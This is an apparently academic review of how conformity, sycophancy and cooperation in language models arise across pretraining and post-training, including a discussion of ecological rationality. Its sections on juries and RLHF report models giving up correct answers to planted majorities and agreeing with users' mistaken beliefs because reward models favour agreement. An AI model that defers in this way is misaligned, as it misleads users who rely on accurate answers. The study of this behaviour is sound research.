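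Comparing a base model with its post-trained version doesn't show where a behaviour comes from if the base model cannot do the task. Base models continue text and often ignore instructions. One that always picks the first option will look like a steady cooperator if that option is to cooperate, and one that picks between two options at random will seem to cooperate half the time, but neither is reacting to its partner. A base model's choices are informative only if they change with something relevant, such as the payoffs.

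Prompt format also makes it difficult to compare base and post-trained models. Post-trained models are trained on prompts with markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and a base model may never have learned these markers. Researchers must either give the two versions different prompts or use a prompt that is unfamiliar to one of them. A base model may also have learned some assistant-like behaviour from chatbot conversations on the web.

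### Conformity in base models

Kumarappan and Mujoo ran the base and post-trained versions of four small models through three forms of their jury experiment. All three forms used the persuasive arguments for a wrong answer and ended by claiming that the sources agreed. They compared each pair only on questions that both versions had answered correctly with a probability above 80%. The base version yielded at least as often as the post-trained one in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Mistral, whose base version still yielded 58% of the time in one and 96% in the other.

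The table shows the share of questions on which each version yielded, with the base version first. The post-trained figures come from a larger set of questions than the base figures, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Named models in the user's message | Unnamed sources in the user's message | The model's own earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% / 76% | 91% / 81% | 100% / 98% |
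| Mistral 7B | 58% / 87% | 74% / 57% | 96% / 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% / 15% | 50% / 25% | 57% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% / 8% | 8% / 11% | 92% / 43% |

The count of 10 in 12 overstates how uniform the pattern is. It includes at least one tie, since both versions of Qwen yielded to named models on 4.8% of the matched questions, and the two versions of Llama hardly differ. The reductions are clearest in Gemma and in Qwen's rate of yielding to its own supposed replies, which fell from 92.0% to 37.9% on matched questions.

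Comparing the models on the same questions also doesn't equalise their confidence. Between 189 and 315 of the 400 questions passed the 80% threshold for the base models, compared with 359 to 400 for the post-trained ones. The post-trained models were probably surer of the shared questions too, which may explain part of their resistance.

The result is still strong evidence that conformity does not require post-training. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the wrong answer overtook the right one at about the same layer in the base and post-trained versions, which suggests that post-training kept the underlying process but changed how easily peers trigger it. The high rates for earlier replies fit the wording account, since a model trained to continue text is likely to predict an answer a fourth time if the transcript shows one speaker giving it three times. But the comparison with base models used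 only the persuasive arguments, so it cannot show whether base models distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

### Preference training and deference to the user

A common explanation for models' deference is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that score highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training could teach sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

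Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which this kind of training increases agreement with a false belief. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It follows that

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average e^(β*r*) of agreeing responses ÷ average e^(β*r*) of correcting responses).

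If the ratio in brackets is 3, a model that agreed with the user 20% of the time will agree 43% of the time after training, and one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 3% of the time. This kind of training can therefore amplify deference but cannot create it in a model that never defers, and it has little effect on a model that is already confident about the facts. Strong training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a few agreeable answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

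To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. Across all the prompts, a model agreed with the user more often after RLHF than before it.

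This is compatible with the jury result because the two comparisons start from different models. The RLHF experiment started from a model already trained on demonstrations, while Kumarappan and Mujoo compared a base model with one that had completed all its post-training. Training on demonstrations could reduce deference by more than preference training increases it. The two experiments also test deference to different speakers. Raters may reward a model for agreeing with its user, but they have no obvious reason to reward it for agreeing with three other models.

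Kumarappan and Mujoo say that attributing conformity to RLHF is "largely wrong". They are right that RLHF is not needed for conformity, but they did not test the models between training stages, so they cannot rule out that RLHF adds to it. Researchers could settle this by running the jury experiment on OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, whose developer has published separate checkpoints after demonstration training and after preference training. For now, the evidence suggests that pretraining is enough to produce conformity to peers and that post-training reduces it in some model families but not others.

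### Cooperation at three stages of training

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) investigated which stage of training produces the memory curse, where some models cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. They studied seven lineages of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each lineage consisted of a base model, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version then trained further on preferences or rewards.

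Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas with 84 different sets of payoffs. The prompt gave the chance of another round (99%), an instruction to maximise long-run points, and a record of either the last two rounds or the last forty. Averaged over the six games with two options, showing forty rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after demonstration training and 10.9 after preference or reward training.

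The first three numeric columns below show this change for each lineage. The last column shows how much the base model responded to payoffs, measured as the largest fall in cooperation in any one of five games as cooperating became less attractive.

| Lineage | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards | Base model's largest response to payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 | 48.8 |
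| Qwen3 8B / Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B / Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 | 1.0 |
| InternLM2 7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 | 0.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 | 0.1 |

Five of the seven base models barely responded to payoffs. With forty rounds visible, SmolLM2's base model cooperated at least 99% of the time in all five of these games, whatever the payoffs. In the traveller's dilemma, where the cooperative choice is a high claim, it nearly always made one of the lowest claims. A preference for the first option listed could explain both results if cooperation and the lowest claim were listed first. Mistral's base model cooperated about half the time in three games, also regardless of payoffs. A model that doesn't respond to payoffs may well not respond to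 its partner's past moves either, so the absence of a memory curse in these base models is not evidence of patience or forgiveness.

In the two lineages whose base models did respond to payoffs, the longer record reduced cooperation more after post-training than before, so unresponsive base models do not explain the whole effect. But two lineages are too few to establish a general rule. Even across all seven, the extra decline is barely distinguishable from zero after demonstration training, though it is clearer after the full post-training sequence.

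Most of the average change had appeared by the end of demonstration training, before any preference training. This may be because demonstrations teach a model to use the information in its prompt. Once a model uses the record of past rounds, it also reacts to the defections in it. Post-training might then reveal a tendency to retaliate that the base model had learned from text but could not apply to the game.

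When copies of a model play each other, changing the checkpoint changes both the player and its partners. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested checkpoints from the two post-training stages using identical records from earlier public-goods games, and compared their choices with the records shown and hidden. When the prompt said that play would probably continue, seeing the records reduced contributions by 16 points after demonstration training and by 22 after preference or reward training. This test did not include the base models.

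### Cooperating less and responding more

With forty rounds visible, the post-trained models cooperated less on average than the base models in every two-option game. They also responded more to payoffs in all five symmetric games. In the public-goods game, as contributing became more costly, average contributions fell from 60% to 57% in base models and from 42% to 31% in models with preference or reward training. Greater sensitivity to payoffs does not necessarily make a model better adapted to the game, because the right response to a change in payoffs may be to keep cooperating.

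The donation game is an example. Each of three players can pay *c* to give *b* to each of the other two. Let *R* be 2*b*/*c*, the total benefit of a donation divided by its cost. A player who stops donating saves *c* now. If the others respond by never donating again, the player loses 2*b* − *c*, or *c*(*R* − 1), in each later round. A 99% chance of continuing means 99 later rounds on average, so it pays to keep donating as long as

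99(*R* − 1) ≥ 1.

The lowest *R* in the experiment was 1.1, so a calculating player with such partners would have kept donating at every payoff tested. The same holds for the public-goods game. But after preference or reward training, models donated only 9 to 12% of the time, and their groups earned less on average than groups of base models in both games. Several base models cooperated almost automatically, and a partner who always defected could have exploited them, so their higher earnings are not evidence of good judgement.

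In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, universal cooperation is wasteful. Every player receives a benefit *B* if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer pays *c*. If all three players volunteer independently with probability *p*, each earns

*B*[1 − (1 − *p*)³] − *cp*

on average, which is highest when 3(1 − *p*)² = *c*/*B*. The best rate therefore falls as volunteering becomes more expensive. The table compares it with the rates of the two lineages whose base models responded to payoffs.

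| Cost as a share of the benefit | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best common rate | 80% | 65% | 54% | 46% |
| OLMo 3, base | 83% | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | 45% | 39% | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 98% | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Nemotron-Cascade, after preference training | 72% | 69% | 48% | 43% |

OLMo's base model was close to the best volunteering rate at the three lower costs, and post-training moved it away. Qwen3's base model volunteered too often, and its post-trained version came close to the best rate. Players who took turns could do even better with a rate of one third, but these results still show that post-training does not consistently improve or worsen how well cooperation fits the payoffs.

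Post-training also made models more sensitive to the future in only some games. Liu and colleagues showed every checkpoint the same invented past rounds and said either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. In the shared-resource game, the prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after demonstration training and 25 after preference or reward training. A player who understood the value of future cooperation would also show more restraint when more rounds were likely. But in the public-goods game, the models contributed 74% of the time in a final round and 73% when play was likely to continue, although contributing in a final round only lowers the player's score.

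The stages of post-training also differ in their effects. The researchers followed Nemotron-Cascade from its Qwen3 base model through six successive stages. With forty rounds visible, cooperation across the six two-option games was 54% in the base model, 39% after training on human preferences and 54% again at the end. Most of the recovery came in the stage right after preference training, which rewarded following explicit instructions. A longer record still reduced cooperation more in the final model than in the base model (10 points against 6), but five runs per condition are too few to be confident in that difference.

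### What base models expect people to do

A base model that plays poorly may still have learned something about reciprocity. Researchers can test for this by giving it a record of a game between other players and reading the probability it assigns to a person's next move. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and 10,050 decisions by people in multi-round games. They left out pairs in which either model gave less than 80% of its probability to the valid answers, which removed many base models that did not follow the task.

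Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the turn-taking game that Akata and colleagues used, base models did better in 81 comparisons and worse in 13. Prompt format does not explain the result, because base models still did better about five times as often as they did worse, whether both versions received plain text or the post-trained model's format.

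The advantage reversed in simpler settings, with post-trained models better at predicting people in one-round games, choices between lotteries and the first round of the longer games. The researchers conclude that post-training shifts a model's expectations towards what people ought to do, which predicts behaviour well until players begin to react to one another. Base models seem to have learned more about how people reciprocate and retaliate over time. Alternatively, they may just be good at continuing patterns, since people often repeat their own previous moves and a model could predict those repetitions without understanding the exchange between the players.

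Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar difference across psychology. They assembled nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of experiments and measured the probability each model assigned to them. Post-training made the models' predictions of these responses worse in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, whether it taught models to follow instructions, to reason or to process images.

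On average, post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people, by 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but the effect has grown. For Qwen's instruction-trained models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. Post-trained models often give more extreme probabilities, which would hurt their scores because people's choices vary. That doesn't fully explain the effect, because these models were also worse at guessing which option a person would choose.

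Further training can make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model further trained on people's choices in earlier experiments. It predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model did, even on tasks outside its training. Whether further training causes the usual loss of human-likeness therefore depends on what developers train the model to do.

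These results suggest that models learn the human pattern of reciprocity largely in pretraining and that post-training changes how they use it. They support the view that the habit comes from imitation. They are weaker evidence about why a post-trained model cooperates in a particular game, because predicting a person's next move is a different task from choosing one's own.

### Cognitive biases and defaults

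The same question arises for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical or rational choice. Earlier work found stronger biases in instruction-trained models than in base models, but instruction training may have either created these biases or brought out ones the base model already had. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests this by cross-tuning, which means training different pretrained models on the same instruction data and the same pretrained model on different instruction data. If instruction data creates the biases, models that share the data should have similar biases; if pretraining creates them, models that share the same pretraining should. The paper finds that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that later training modifies them.

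This is compatible with the finding that post-training makes models less human-like, because a model also predicts people less well when its bias becomes stronger than theirs.

The main experiments on defaults (the resource game, the basket game and the simulated grocery store) used only post-trained models, so they did not compare training stages. Cross-tuning gives some reason to expect that default-following also begins in pretraining, but default-following differs from many other biases because keeping a default can be a way of complying with the prompt. Developers train assistants to comply, so default-following could plausibly start or grow in post-training.

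OLMo 3's public checkpoints would allow a direct test. Researchers could measure how far a default pulls answers towards it in the base model and after each later training stage, and compare this with the pull of a number that appears in the prompt but isn't a default. If only the later checkpoints moved more towards the default than towards the other number, post-training would have taught them to treat defaults differently.

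## What ecological rationality could mean for a system fitted to text

If models learn to conform and reciprocate mainly in pretraining, they pick up these habits while predicting text and then apply them to other tasks, such as answering exam questions or shopping. A habit that suits one task can fail in another, so whether a model's conformity is ecologically rational depends on what counts as its environment. At least four environments are plausible: the text the model learned to predict, the human social world the text records, the rewards of post-training, and the settings in which people use the model.

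### What the claim needs

Ecological rationality depends on how well a rule fits its environment. Anyone who claims that a rule is ecologically rational therefore has to specify the rule, the environment and a standard of success, and give evidence that the rule meets the standard because of some feature of that environment.

*Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer tournament in which Hertwig and Leonidas Spiliopoulos tested ten strategies for one-round games. One was a simple rule that picks the option with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent chose at random. The two researchers varied the number of options, how far the players' interests conflicted and how many payoffs were hidden, which gave 969 environments. They scored each strategy by several criteria, such as its results against the worst possible opponent. Experiments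 on conformity in language models often cover just one environment, in which the majority is wrong.

The rule "adopt the answer most sources state" leaves open whether to count speakers or lines of text, and whether to include the agent's own answer. Suppose the agent counts distinct speakers and adopts their most common answer, whatever it thought before. The rule succeeds if this makes the agent more accurate than keeping its own answer would.

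The two strategies differ only when the agent and the majority disagree. Following the majority gains a right answer when only the majority is right and loses one when only the agent is right. Over many questions, it is the better strategy exactly when the majority is right more often than the agent. Now suppose that in a share *h* of cases someone has arranged for the majority to be wrong. In all other cases, the majority is right with probability *a*, and the agent alone is always right with probability *m*. Following the majority is then better only if (1 − *h*)*a* > *m*, or

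*h* < 1 − *m*/*a*.

If the majority is normally right 90% of the time and the agent 70%, following the majority improves the agent's accuracy as long as fewer than 22% of majorities are rigged. If the agent improves to 85%, the limit falls below 6%. A rule that helps a weak model may therefore no longer help its stronger successor, even if the sources stay the same.

### One rule in four environments

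In pretraining, a model learns to give a high probability to the token that comes next. A document that has stated an answer five times will probably state it again, whether the answer is a fact or a popular myth. Following the majority therefore predicts text well, whatever the sources know. It would work even if the model counted lines instead of speakers, since one author's repetitions also predict further repetition. There are exceptions, such as accounts of Asch's experiments, where a good predictor should expect the student to resist the majority more often than not.

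A majority is good evidence if its members formed their opinions separately, but text only partly records whether they did. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats two states of the world as equivalent if no text could distinguish them. Suppose six people praise a restaurant. In one world all six have eaten there, and in another five are repeating what the first one said. If everything anyone writes is the same in both worlds, no amount of text can teach a model to trust the six more in the first world. Real text usually contains clues, such as shared phrasing or someone later exposing the copying, so a model could learn to tell some independent majorities from copied ones.

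The same paper points out that models also change the world they learn about, because the text they produce enters later training data. This could make the rule less suited to its environment over time. If more of the sources an agent reads come from related models, their agreement will more often reflect shared errors.

In post-training, success means a high reward. A program that checks answers rewards an agent for following a majority only when the majority is right, so this training could teach a model when to follow. But the training problems would have to include other sources' answers, some right and some wrong, because a model that always solves problems alone gets more accurate without learning how to treat a majority. Rewards based on human judgments create a different environment, where deferring to a mistaken user can earn a higher reward than correcting them, even though it produces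 wrong answers. Reward models scored deference higher on some prompts in the experiment on RLHF and sycophancy.

People use models in settings too different to count as a single environment, so a rule such as following the majority could fit one setting and fail in another. An agent comparing reports from separate laboratories will usually do well to follow the majority. An agent that polls several copies of one model gains little from their agreement, and an agent reading a shop's reviews may be deliberately misled, because the shop can write them itself.

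For someone who wants right answers, only the settings where the model is used matter directly. The other three environments help explain why a model has the rule and when it may have learned to apply it. The rule's fit to one environment does not excuse its failure in another. If an agent has just consulted five copies of itself, for example, it is no defence that crowds are usually right in human life. With four environments to choose from, a defender can nearly always find one that a behaviour fits. As *The Roots of Rationality* warns, without clear constraints "everything could be explained as optimal in some form".

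### Whether the rule needs a history

A rule might fit an environment by luck or through a process that kept it because it worked there. *Two types of ecological rationality* (Dekker and Remic, 2018) compares two uses of the term that bear on this difference. The economist Vernon Smith applies it to norms and traditions that emerged through biological and cultural evolution, while Gigerenzer applies it to strategies that exploit the structure of information in an environment.

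A rule can be ecologically rational in Gigerenzer's sense regardless of how it originated. Splitting money equally among investments would work just as well if someone had picked the rule by rolling dice. Likewise, if a model's conformity produces right answers because its sources are accurate and independent, the rule fits its environment, however the model acquired it.

The reason training kept a rule matters more for predicting a model's behavior in untested cases. If training kept the rule because it gave right answers, the model probably also learned some sensitivity to the situations in which the rule fails, but there is less reason to expect this if the rule was kept because it predicted text. Pretraining selects rules that predict text in every model, and rewards for correct answers can also select rules that give right answers.

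However, learning the structure of an environment may not require feedback on success. Hertwig and colleagues say an important problem for their theory is whether people can adapt through incidental learning, in which nobody tells them if they were right. Pretraining is similar because it corrects a model's predictions of text but not its judgments about the world. A model could learn this way that independent witnesses are more reliable than people repeating a rumour, if text describes the difference often enough.

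### An agent in an unfamiliar environment

A rule that worked in one environment may fail when an agent moves to another, and philosophers disagree about whether the agent then becomes irrational. Most theories of ecological rationality are externalist, meaning that whether a strategy is rational depends partly on facts about the environment that the agent may be unable to know. They resemble reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

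The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* discusses a well-known objection to reliabilism. Suppose a demon constantly deceives someone who has exactly your experiences. This person's perception and memory almost never produce true beliefs, yet the person seems just as justified as you are. A model can be in a similar position. Two prompts may show it the same six answers, which are honest in one prompt and written by an experimenter to mislead in the other. An externalist would have to call the same response rational in the first case and irrational in the second, although the model has the same information in both.

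Some reliabilists reply that we should judge a process by its reliability in normal worlds, or in the thinker's home world. If a model's home world is the human world that its training text describes, this standard is too lenient. It would count conformity as rational wherever majorities in that world are usually right, even after the model has been told in its prompt that these particular sources are worthless.

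In *Ecological rationality without externalism*, Thorstad (2026) develops an account of rationality that is relative to the environment but not externalist. He argues that it retains many advantages of externalist theories while avoiding their main problems, and applies it to people caught in poverty traps. He does not discuss language models, but an account of this kind plausibly implies that whether a rule remains reasonable in a new environment depends on the information the agent has about that environment. A rule that had served the agent well would remain reasonable only until the agent had signs that conditions had changed.

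This standard is more forgiving than accuracy, but some models fail it too. The small models in Hu and Qu's study often gave up correct answers even when they were told in the prompt that the inserted text was a random string. The models in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, made good use of the information in the prompt about each source's accuracy.

The decision to use a model should depend on its accuracy in the intended setting, since a user who acts on a wrong answer is no better off if the answer was reasonable given the prompt. Judging the answer against the information in the prompt is more useful for deciding what to fix. If the model ignored a warning in the prompt, it needs further training. If there was no warning, stating in the prompt where the sources come from may be enough.

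Judging a model by the information it had does not excuse every apparent bias. Thorstad defends several alleged biases in language models, including one in code generation, but concludes that the framing effects in another study are real and undesirable.

### Realistic problems generated from text

The best evidence that text preserves the structure of everyday problems comes from Jagadish and colleagues. In addition to the classification problems described earlier, they had Anthropic's Claude 2 generate about 10,000 problems in which one quantity predicts another. Claude first named a pair of quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then produced 20 pairs of values. A straight line, usually a rising one, best described about 75% of the relationships. Another 12% were exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. The researchers compared these problems with 60 real datasets and report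 that the mix mirrors regularities in the real world.

Claude must have learned how such quantities vary together from its training data, since it had never measured them itself. However, the prompt may have made the relationships tidier than real ones, because it introduced the user as a psychologist planning an experiment on how people learn functions, and such experiments often use simple curves. The comparison with real data is therefore stronger evidence than the proportions alone.

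Jagadish and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the generated problems to predict the correct answer to a new case from earlier cases in the same problem. In one set of problems, the network chose the better of two options described by four features. The researchers generated about 7,000 such problems for each of three environments. In the first, the features came in order of importance. In the second, a higher value on any feature made an option better. In the third, the prompt asked for neither pattern.

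The network trained in the first environment gave most weight to a few features, the second weighted all four almost equally, and the third fell in between. On a measure of how unequal the weights were, they scored 0.34, 0.07 and 0.18 respectively. A network that used only one feature would have scored 0.75, so the first network's strategy only partly matched the "one-reason" heuristic. Still, ordinary training produced strategies that suited each environment without anyone programming a heuristic. People used similar strategies in matching experiments.

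Claude only wrote the problems, and separate networks learned to solve them, so this does not show that Claude or any other language model uses such strategies. Those networks learned from correct answers, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from whatever people wrote. Language models used directly to predict people's choices did worse than the specially trained networks.

The same method could provide a benchmark for conformity. A language model would generate realistic cases in which several people answer a question, specifying how much each person knows and who copied whom. A network trained to find the correct answers would learn when to follow the majority in that environment. Researchers could check whether language models follow majorities in the same cases.

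### The difficulty of choosing the right heuristic

An agent with several simple rules also needs a way to choose between them, and finding a good one may be much harder than applying any of the rules. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) describes an environment as a list of situations, each specifying which events are present or absent and which actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action. The agent takes the action paired with the first cue that applies, or a default action if none does. A selector, built in the same way, chooses which heuristic to use. Imitating the majority, keeping a default and tit-for-tat can all be written as heuristics of this kind.

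The selector and the heuristics together make up a toolbox, and its ecological rationality is

number of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action ÷ total number of situations.

With ten actions and 40 possible events, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Rich and colleagues prove that finding a good one is NP-hard, which the number of toolboxes alone does not show, because some huge search problems have shortcuts. A fast method that always solved this problem would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

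The problem stays hard even if a good toolbox is certain to exist, and even if there are only two actions. It also stays hard when the agent starts with a toolbox that fits and only one event, situation or action changes. A small change in the environment can require changes throughout the toolbox, so a process that improves it step by step can get stuck. The proof covers learning as well as evolution, so it also applies to training a model.

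Rich and colleagues respond to the objection that people evidently do succeed with heuristics. They argue that researchers choose both the task and the environment in the best-known examples, and that showing a rule works in an environment does not explain how evolution or learning could have found the match. They also reject luck as an explanation, because the environment keeps changing and people would have to be lucky repeatedly.

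A better reply is that the proof concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that works in every environment the definition allows, but the environments that people and models actually meet may be much easier. Rich and colleagues accept this possibility and ask defenders of the theory to identify the features that make real environments easier. In a small example from Jagadish and colleagues, training gave networks a suitable strategy in each of three structured environments. But each network faced only one environment and never had to choose between strategies, as the selector must.

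The objection means we can't assume that language models choose their heuristics well just because they have had a great deal of training, though they may still do so. It also doesn't favour the view that models reason their way to the right choice, because exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable in general too. An agent that reasons about which rule to use must also decide how long to take over that decision. In an abstract on PhilPeople, Thorstad describes this as a regress of higher-order decision problems.

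### Convention as the basis of decisions

Imitation can pass on a rule that works. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats following convention as the basic way people decide. It models a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain, who decides what to do by completing patterns learned from a culture. The person usually does this by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

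People can also list their options, work out the consequences and choose the option with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues regard this as another norm that people learn in communities that expect it. An economist may have a paper rejected for violating the axioms of expected utility, just as someone who talks loudly in a cinema gets disapproving looks.

In this theory, a convention is a behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If we replaced some of a person's memories of others doing one thing with memories of others doing another, that person would become more likely to do the second thing, and the larger the share we replaced, the more likely it would be. The rule "adopt the answer most sources state" comes close to applying this definition to answers. Leibo and colleagues say that such decision procedures can be viewed as heuristics, citing Gigerenzer.

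Their example of skill without calculation is bow making among the Hadza, a people of Tanzania. By imitation, expert makers produce bows that provide most of the meat in their diet, yet they do not know some of the trade-offs in the design. Most participants in the study justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

The theory still leaves open the question of fit. Leibo and colleagues say that norms persist partly because they work, but that some have no practical effect and others do harm. A badly designed bow fails on the next hunt, but a taboo on a harmless food may never be tested in this way. Someone who learned both by imitation could follow them in the same way, even though only the bow design survives because of its results. A bow maker who does not know the design's trade-offs might also struggle with an unfamiliar wood, much as a model might struggle when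 its sources stop being independent.

The theory is also too flexible to settle how a model makes a particular decision. In the Snowdrift experiment, three models mostly followed the payoffs until the prompt said the user also cared about agreeing with the community, and then mostly followed the community. Leibo and colleagues could explain both results by saying the prompts activated different norms. To make this explanation testable, they would have to predict which prompt activates which norm.

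Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theory because it needs only one mechanism and no separate assumptions about what people want. But that mechanism is a network trained on an entire culture, which brings in a vast number of assumptions that nobody has listed. The theory also explains little about reciprocity. It concerns norms among strangers, and Leibo and colleagues set aside tit-for-tat theories as being about partners who know each other.

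The remaining difference between a heuristic and an imitation is whether the model has also learned when to use the rule. Human writing describes people who follow crowds, but also editors who trace six news reports back to one source and count them once. A model that imitated both would give less weight to copied answers.
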